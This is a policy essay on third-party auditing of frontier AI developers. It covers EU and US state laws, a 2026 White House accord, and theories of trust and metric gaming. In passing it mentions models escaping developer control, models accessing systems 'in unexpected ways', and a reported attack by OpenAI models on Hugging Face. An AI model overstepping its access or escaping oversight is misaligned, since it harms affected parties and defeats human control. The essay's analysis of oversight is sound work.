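In December 2026, no American or European law in force required a frontier AI developer to hire an outside auditor for its models. Illinois will require one from 2028. Until then, developers must by law publish certain documents and answer regulators, but most outside examination of their models depends on promises. Outsiders need to know whether the public record will show that a company has met its legal duties and kept its promises.

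### A European code with two exceptions

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act leaves open whether an outsider must do any of the evaluation.

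The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, while one that doesn't has to satisfy the Commission some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

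Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment, or if the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Few people do this work, so a search could realistically fail, but nobody may apply because the company offers evaluators poor access or little time.

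After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their models and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith. This is a limited version of the safe harbours that researchers asked for in 2024.

A signatory sends its risk report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must include any available findings from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The public gets at most a summary, which can omit commercially sensitive details, so outsiders often can't tell whether an outside test took place. If the documents the Commission has requested aren't enough to determine whether a provider complied, it can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This testing is the strongest outside check now available, because the developer can neither decline it nor choose who carries it out. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual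 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Publishing a plan and following it

The US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but several states have regulated it anyway. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. California was the first state to require this, with SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it amended in 2026, and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three laws use the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

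| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same | The same |
| What an outside auditor checks | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance with the law, and the company's internal controls |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report |
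| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which is much narrower than quality or reliability. In California and Illinois, the term means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to 10,000 people, one at a time, would fall outside the definition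 even if it hurt all of them.

Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework under SB 53, but the company decides what the framework contains. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. In its report on each model, a developer must also disclose the extent of third-party involvement, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. A developer that truthfully reported no such involvement would apparently comply.

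It is much harder to see whether a company has followed its framework, as the argument over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex showed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state would probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cited an expert report on AI policy for California, which used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the available evidence. The OpenAI dispute supports the group's argument, because the critics had to rely on the company's own admissions.

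New York's law adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and the office is due to publish annual reports. The public may eventually learn more from the office than from the developers, but it does not replace an auditor who examines a company's records.

### Illinois adds an auditor

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as the feature that sets Illinois apart. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls.

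The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses several objections to audits that companies arrange for themselves. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The lead auditor has to sign a report that describes the methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs.

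Outsiders will also be able to see which companies have accepted that the law applies to them. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that file. If a company on the list publishes no audit, people can ask why. New York City's hiring law has no such list, so outsiders can't distinguish an employer that broke the law from one that never used a covered tool. A developer could still fail to register, but there are few companies of this size, and people would notice if a famous one were missing.

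Redaction is a bigger weakness. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials apparently see little more than the public does, because the developer sends them the redacted report and can keep its redactions if they ask for access. The attorney general might obtain the full version through a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

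The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must retain an auditor every year and publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report, so a company that hires an auditor in January 2028 and receives the report in December could publish in January 2029. For most of that time, outsiders couldn't tell whether the audit was slow or the company was disputing a bad result.

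The auditor may also miss what employees know. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside auditors among these recipients. An engineer who tells the auditor that a required test is usually delayed would therefore have less explicit protection than one who tells the attorney general. Adding auditors to the list of recipients would be a simple improvement.

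The developer's own framework will mostly determine what the audit proves. Illinois requires the framework to cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and manages risks from using its models internally, but lets the company choose the thresholds. An auditor applying this law to the Codex dispute would at least have had to state whether OpenAI had materially departed from its framework, and why. She would have found much less to report under the looser framework that OpenAI later designated under California's law. The word "substantially" leaves more room for disagreement, since two competent auditors could find the same lapse and differ on whether the company passed.

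The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unlike accountants, auditors of frontier AI are still writing their standards, so for the first few years they will probably have to choose much of the method themselves.

The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue that brings a company under the law and a smaller share of the largest developers' revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change their behaviour, but a public finding of non-compliance might, because customers, investors and people suing the company could use it.

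Federal law could also override the audit requirement before audits begin. Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and Congress has already considered overriding state AI rules. The Illinois law lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state has designated. Those rules must require third-party audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own, so a voluntary federal scheme wouldn't qualify.

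### Two more states, and no audits yet

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* covers Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition, an advocacy group, contributed to the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills, so it has reason to present them as a success. By its own description, the California and Virginia laws prepare for audits but don't require any developer to undergo one.

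California passed two bills in 2026 on outside checks of AI. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill appears to require developers to hire a verification organization or auditor, or to penalize those that don't. The bills could therefore make third-party checks in California easier to interpret without making them more common.

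The Transparency Coalition describes California's AB 1405 as prohibiting anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. A 2025 version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, was narrower. From January 2027, it would have required auditors to enrol before doing "covered audits", which are those that a state law requires an independent third party to perform. The narrower rule is better because it would control who can sign an audit that a law relies on, whereas a broad one could threaten reporters and academics who test commercial AI systems without permission and publish the results.

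Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license verification organisations and to recommend a bill, so it requires nothing of developers yet. If the commission recommends a bill, legislators could consider licensing in early 2027.

### Proposals in Washington

The main federal measure so far is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that it created a framework under which officials can spend up to a month checking the most capable models for national security threats before developers release them. Participation is voluntary. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it remains secret, outsiders can't tell what the government tests, which results would concern it, or whether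 a developer that claims to have taken part did everything asked of it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports it. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let evaluators in voluntarily, but either company can end its arrangement. A legal duty would make it harder to dismiss a critical evaluator, provided the law also controlled who chooses the replacement. Outsiders' ability to confirm compliance would depend on what the evaluators were free to publish.

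In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, instead proposed an American standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and punishes rule-breakers. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

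Self-regulation of this kind draws on the industry's expertise, and the industry can change a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. But FINRA has authority because American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI body without comparable backing could publish excellent tests and still have no power over a company that failed one and left. It would also have to publish a list of members and the result for each released model so that outsiders could check compliance.

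Elon Musk has suggested that developers, including "three or four" leading Chinese companies, test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. Each company would also have to give its unreleased products to competitors. Someone independent would need to judge the results, so the proposal doesn't settle who should do the checking.

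Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments need supporting measures, including measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, and a duty to fix what assessors find. Without a clear allocation of responsibilities, she said, evaluators could end up as "a checkbox exercise". The Illinois law meets some of these needs by requiring publication and recommendations, but it doesn't require the developer to adopt the recommendations.

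### "Morally binding"

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an internal team address the risks, and work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether the controls worked. They also promised that a board committee would evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

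Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into laws over time, though Trump still opposed federal legislation when he signed.

The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. In October, the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the six companies accepted at the December meeting.

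| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor announces the appointment |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because the commitment is to make an announcement |
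| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Hardly, since a company that holds no meeting can still claim to have aimed for one |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the first report were two years away. The reported terms also don't require anyone to publish that report. It goes to the board, which may act on it, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of the result.

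Even so, the dates are an improvement. If a company has named no auditor by January, journalists and a task force that has publicly warned it will ask why. Anthropic and OpenAI may argue that they have already met this commitment because METR and others are working inside them, but it is an open question whether those evaluators count as auditors.

### An auditor with nothing to audit against

The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose commercial ties, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. She gives the example of an auditor who agrees to examine a narrow set of controls and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. This could happen even if the report were accurate and the company truthfully announced that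 it had passed.

The schedule creates another problem because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor can usefully start by examining existing controls, and an early appointment might improve the standards. But an auditor who helps write a company's standards and then judges the company against them is reviewing some of her own work. If she stays out of the drafting, the company sets its standards alone, and they can differ from those of other companies.

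The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether internal controls worked. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could mean a few weeks of documents and interviews, whereas monitoring models suggests continuous technical access. A company could choose the cheaper interpretation and claim to have complied.

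The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which comes closer to a requirement that somebody could check. An auditor could search records of internal use for unauthorised access and count the cases, but would still need a rule for what counts as "unexpected". The records would also have to cover all the company's models, and OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of its models.

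Neither the White House nor the companies appear to have answered Desai directly. At the signing, more than five weeks before she published her criticism, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the accord "a start" and not "the only thing we will ever do". Trump had told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Zuckerberg's remark is a fair defence of an incomplete agreement, but the December meeting was a chance to fill the gap, and the reported terms still don't define an auditor. The complexity Trump described is a reason to set qualifications, because it makes an unqualified assessor more likely to miss something.

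Others reject the whole approach. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face. Lawsuits are slow and start after the harm, but the company being sued doesn't choose the judge, and a court can order the company to hand over documents that an auditor under the accord might never see.

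The companies could make their promises under the accord checkable without waiting for Congress. By 31 December, each could publish its auditor's name, any financial ties to the auditor, the scope of the work, the standards to be applied and the date of the first report. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires audits. A 2027 audit that followed the Illinois rules could serve as that trial and as a check on the companies' promises, and the published report would let outsiders judge whether the auditor had examined anything important.

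## Does passing outside checks show that conduct is trustworthy?

An AI developer may hire a qualified auditor, give her good access and receive a clean report, but economists and auditing researchers have given reasons to doubt that this shows the company is trustworthy. Concluding that a rival without a report is untrustworthy fits the ISO/IEC definition, which makes verifiability part of trustworthiness, but it conflicts with how some philosophers understand trust.

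### Trust without checking

Annette Baier's 1986 philosophy paper *Trust and Antitrust* defines trust as accepting that someone could harm you while not expecting them to. People accept this risk because they can't look after everything they value alone, and anyone in a position to help look after something can also damage it. The person they trust also needs some discretion. Even a child sent to post a letter may find the mailbox sealed and have to work out that he should bring the letter home.

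Discretion is hard to check. A surgeon who harms a patient through carelessness can say that she did what seemed best at the time, and Baier considers this kind of disguised harm the special danger of trust. A patient could reduce the danger by dictating every step, but would then lose the surgeon's judgement. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes a later article in which Baier says that only those with limited knowledge of other people, and usually even less control over them, can give trust, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust anyone.

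The sepsis vendor's promise to retest its tool after every update is easy to check, but the hospital also relies on the vendor's engineers to notice problems that no contract mentions. Suppose an engineer realises that a laboratory has changed its units, which will distort the scores, and she phones the ward. Her conduct is trustworthy even if nobody would have known had she gone home instead. Conduct can therefore be trustworthy in the everyday sense without being verifiable.

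Baier also distinguishes trust, which depends on good will, from reliance, which can depend on fear, habit or greed. Shoppers who no longer trust strangers not to poison the food can still rely on the strangers' fear of a security guard. Outside checks mostly give people grounds for reliance. A vendor that fears a bad report will retest its tool while the audits continue, and patients benefit whatever its motive, but the hospital learns little about what the vendor would do if the audits stopped. In her lectures *Trust*, Baier names belief in the other person's competence alongside belief in their good will. A test of the sepsis tool is much better evidence of the vendor's competence than of its good will.

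Baier thinks reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence, or at least no good grounds for expecting harm. According to *Baier's Hume*, a study of her work, she counts both constant checking and refusing to check anything for fear of giving offence as failures of trust.

### What strangers need

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argues that "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete". Anyone with complete proof would not need trust. Auditors can examine a company's accounts, but somebody then has to trust the auditors.

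O'Neill still sees a need for checks, because she wants people to place trust with good judgement, and that takes evidence. Friends can question each other and see over time whether the answers turn out to be true. Strangers can do something similar only if they can trace a specific claim to its source and test that source's honesty and reliability. Publishing more information doesn't help people who have no way to assess it.

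A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use a sepsis tool needs this kind of evidence. Without it, she can't tell a decent vendor from one that merely sounds decent. The person Baier describes accepts a risk to something of her own. The regulator accepts a risk on behalf of patients who may never have heard of the tool, so for decisions like hers, having no reason for suspicion is not enough.

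O'Neill criticises the checks that British public services had adopted, which relied on targets and league tables. She argues that officials chose indicators for ease of measurement and control. A school then had a reason to pick the exam board with the easiest papers, and a hospital had a reason to favour the procedures that shortened its waiting list fastest, even if other patients needed treatment more. Professionals who did good work could still be distrusted.

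Part of her evidence is weak. She observes that reported mistrust rose while these controls spread. But she also argues, convincingly, that polls are poor evidence of whom people trust, since those who say they distrust hospital consultants still get cross when their operations are delayed. If so, the polls can't show that the controls damaged trust. Her examples of perverse incentives don't depend on polls and are much more persuasive.

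Her alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some freedom to run themselves and explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence. For AI, this resembles METR's work inside Anthropic more than New York City's impact ratio for hiring software. Any competent person can recalculate a ratio, but readers of an expert's judgement have to trust the expert, so the expert's independence matters even more.

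### Organisations built for the auditor

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argues that organisations expecting an audit formalise their work so that there is something to audit. Auditors can't examine everything, so they tend to check an organisation's internal control systems instead of its results. Organisations and auditors can then both do their jobs well without anyone finding out whether the underlying work is any good.

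Suppose the sepsis vendor's engineers spend Friday mornings on the wards talking to nurses. These visits leave no records, so before its first audit the vendor replaces them with a monthly feedback form. The auditor can confirm that the vendor sent out 12 forms and answered every comment within five days, so the vendor now looks better run. But a nurse who would have told an engineer that the alerts come too late may not bother to write it on a form.

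Power's critics wanted to know what mechanism keeps such effects going. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) points to his later model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor follow what happened. He argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that the trail also shapes the dispositions of people in the organisation. If he is right, the vendor's engineers may come to regard the form as the real work and the conversations as a distraction, even in a year without an audit.

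This argument makes good controls weaker evidence of good results, but it gives no reason to stop checking them. Power himself wrote in The Independent in the 1990s that audits, "and often very demanding ones", are necessary because the public sector and business tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside oversight. He objected that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability.

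An auditor can answer much of his criticism by working backwards from results. She could choose 100 discharged patients at random, find those whose sepsis the tool missed, and ask which control should have caught each miss. A buyer with reports on several vendors could also check whether the vendors with the best marks for controls have the best results. If they don't, the marks are a poor guide to results.

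### Forty hours a week

Even an auditor who measures results can't measure all of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when someone has several tasks and only some can be measured. Its motivating example is a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

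A simple version of their model fits the sepsis vendor. The vendor's quality team is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. It can spend *m* hours improving the accuracy figure, which an auditor measures, and *u* hours following up nurses' complaints, which nobody can measure. Patients need both, so let the value of the team's work be *m* × *u*. An hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other.

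| Pay | Hours on accuracy | Hours on complaints | Value to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus a bonus for accuracy | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary, the team has no reason to prefer either task, so it splits its time as its manager asks. With the bonus, it earns more by spending each hour on accuracy. The audited figure improves, but the team works ten hours longer and produces nothing of value.

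Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this result. If the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same attention, a fixed wage works better than any pay that rises or falls in proportion to the measured result. This depends on strong assumptions. When the tasks compete less directly, a modest bonus may be worthwhile, and when one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can improve both. For example, if engineers earn a bonus for keeping accurate error logs, those logs will also make nurses' complaints easier to investigate.

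The model may explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so a builder can't easily meet the deadline by doing shoddy work. Another plausible explanation, which Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would invalidate the deadline.

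Measurement can also go wrong when people raise a score without doing anything useful. Holmstrom (2018), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, includes a model of this. Let *e* be the team's effort to improve the sepsis tool, and *g* its effort to tune the tool to the auditor's test cases. The score rises by *e* + *g*, but patients gain only *e*. Suppose the effort costs the team *e*²/2 + *g*²/2, and it earns *a* for each point on the score. It will increase both kinds of effort until one more unit would cost *a*, so *e* = *g* = *a*. The patients' gain minus the cost of the effort is then

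*a* − (*a*²/2 + *a*²/2) = *a* − *a*².

This reaches its maximum of ¼ when *a* is ½. If *a* is 1, the team earns the full value of a real improvement for every point, and the wasted effort cancels the entire gain.

Holmstrom describes real cases of manipulation. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure from sales targets, opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test. These cases show that strong pressure can lead people to manipulate results, but they don't show how often this happens.

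A vendor that can't sell without a certificate has a strong incentive to get one. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for accuracy doesn't draw anyone away from handling complaints. This helps within the vendor, but its managers also want the certificate, and they can still assign more people to the tasks that count toward it.

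Surprise checks also affect managers. Suppose an auditor could assess a vendor's handling of complaints by interviewing nurses, but has time to examine only complaints or accuracy. If she chooses by tossing a coin after the vendor's team has done its work, an hour spent on complaints is as likely to count as an hour spent on accuracy, so the vendor has no reason to neglect either. Random selection doesn't help with work that nobody knows how to assess. The auditor should list such work in her report so that readers don't assume she found it satisfactory.

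### Reasons that outsiders can't follow

Some work is hard to assess because only experts can recognise when it is done well. O'Neill worried that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth". Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that demanding public explanations can also change what experts do.

A skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs urgent help. She judges by a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that she might struggle to describe. If she has to justify each decision to people without medical training, she may invent an official reason and carry on as before. She may instead make only the decisions she can justify in terms they accept. Or she may begin to decide by the official criteria alone. Nguyen regards this last response as the most damaging because it makes experts "reason like beginners".

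Nguyen draws on studies of institutions that adopted simple public measures. Charity Navigator, an American watchdog, long ranked charities largely by how little they spent on administration, which pushed some charities to employ too few people to work effectively. The US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could appear to be failing. Administrators at American law schools at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other values, but within a decade most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal.

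AI evaluators could respond in the same way. Suppose an experienced tester notices an odd answer from a model and wants to spend a week investigating it. If her organisation has to report the number of tests it completed, she will be under pressure to run another standard benchmark instead.

The argument weakens the case for public disclosure more than the case for verifiability, because a developer can explain its reasoning to specialist auditors without making it understandable to everyone. Nguyen agrees that scrutiny by other experts distorts experts' work less than public scrutiny does, but points out that it satisfies only people who trust the field. One philosophy department can grade another's student essays, but this won't reassure a state legislator who thinks all philosophy is nonsense. Likewise, a favourable METR report won't reassure someone who believes that everyone working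 on frontier AI is too tolerant of risk.

Auditors' expertise can also be incomplete. Nguyen considers public transparency easier to justify for COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, because its developers had to choose between different ideas of fairness. Machine learning specialists have no special authority on that choice. An audit team made up entirely of engineers would also lack that authority.

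When people agree on what counts as success, outsiders can measure outcomes instead of relying on explanations. The paediatrician could write down her judgement of each baby before the test results arrive, and after 200 cases a colleague could compare her judgements with the results without having to follow her reasoning. This method is less useful for judging whether a company has been "responsible" with AI, because people disagree about what that means. Nguyen also warns that a public measure of success may replace a goal that the experts understand better.

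For scientific fields, Nguyen sees some hope in an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Most people can't judge theoretical physicists, but they can see that bridges stay up, so they can trust engineers, who trust materials scientists, who trust physicists. AI evaluation doesn't yet have many results that outsiders can judge this easily. Evaluators could begin to build a record by publishing dated predictions about how models will behave after release, so that outsiders could later see whose judgement was good.

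### Audit washing

Some writers on AI policy use "audit washing" for audits that only make a company look accountable. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. In the German Marshall Fund paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn that audits without clear standards can provide false assurance. They want policymakers to settle who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is done and how.

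Facebook's auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, accepted the ages users state. A parent who reads the audit's conclusion without its method may think the auditor confirmed much more.

Passing a check is stronger evidence of good conduct when bad performers rarely pass. Rough calculations from the pollution experiment in Gujarat show how much this can vary. When plants chose and paid their auditors, about 66% of the readings reported as legal actually were, compared with 56% of all readings, so a favourable report gave the regulator very little information. Under the reformed system, about 93% of the readings reported as legal actually were, compared with 62% of all readings. The reports looked much the same under both systems, so readers needed to know how the auditors worked to judge which reports to believe.

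Commercial auditors such as Desai want stricter rules for auditors rather than fewer audits. That view has some support, because nearly all the first audits under the Digital Services Act included negative findings, which would be odd if they existed only to make the platforms look good.

The accusation of audit washing can also become impossible to refute. If critics take a bad report as proof that a company is bad and a good report as proof that the auditor was too lenient, no audit can count in a company's favour. Critics should therefore have to say what an auditor failed to test and why it matters. Solarova and colleagues did this when they compared how auditors had tested the same obligation on different platforms.

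Auditors can make such criticism easier by stating the limits of their work next to their conclusions. The sepsis auditor might write, "The vendor retested 11 of its 12 releases. I did not examine how it handles complaints." Her contract could require the vendor to quote both sentences whenever it quotes either. The vendor could then no longer hide the second sentence from customers, though some would still read only the first.

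### Being trustworthy and giving others reason to believe it

A vendor of sepsis AI can keep perfect records and pass every audit while neglecting whatever the auditors don't examine. A hospital has good reason to believe that this vendor does what the auditors checked, but would be wrong to assume the same about everything else. Another vendor might test every release, investigate every complaint and admit its mistakes, but keep poor records. That vendor is trustworthy, although a hospital that has never dealt with it has little reason to believe so.

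Under the ISO/IEC definition, the careful vendor does not yet count as trustworthy. This is a sensible rule for buyers, because a hospital owes its patients better reasons than a good feeling about a supplier. But it is misleading about the vendor's conduct, which would not improve just because the vendor started keeping records. The hospital can turn down the careful vendor's tool without accusing anyone of dishonesty, and ask the vendor to return with a year of test reports. If the hospital buys the other tool in the meantime, it should ask its own nurses whether anyone answers their complaints.
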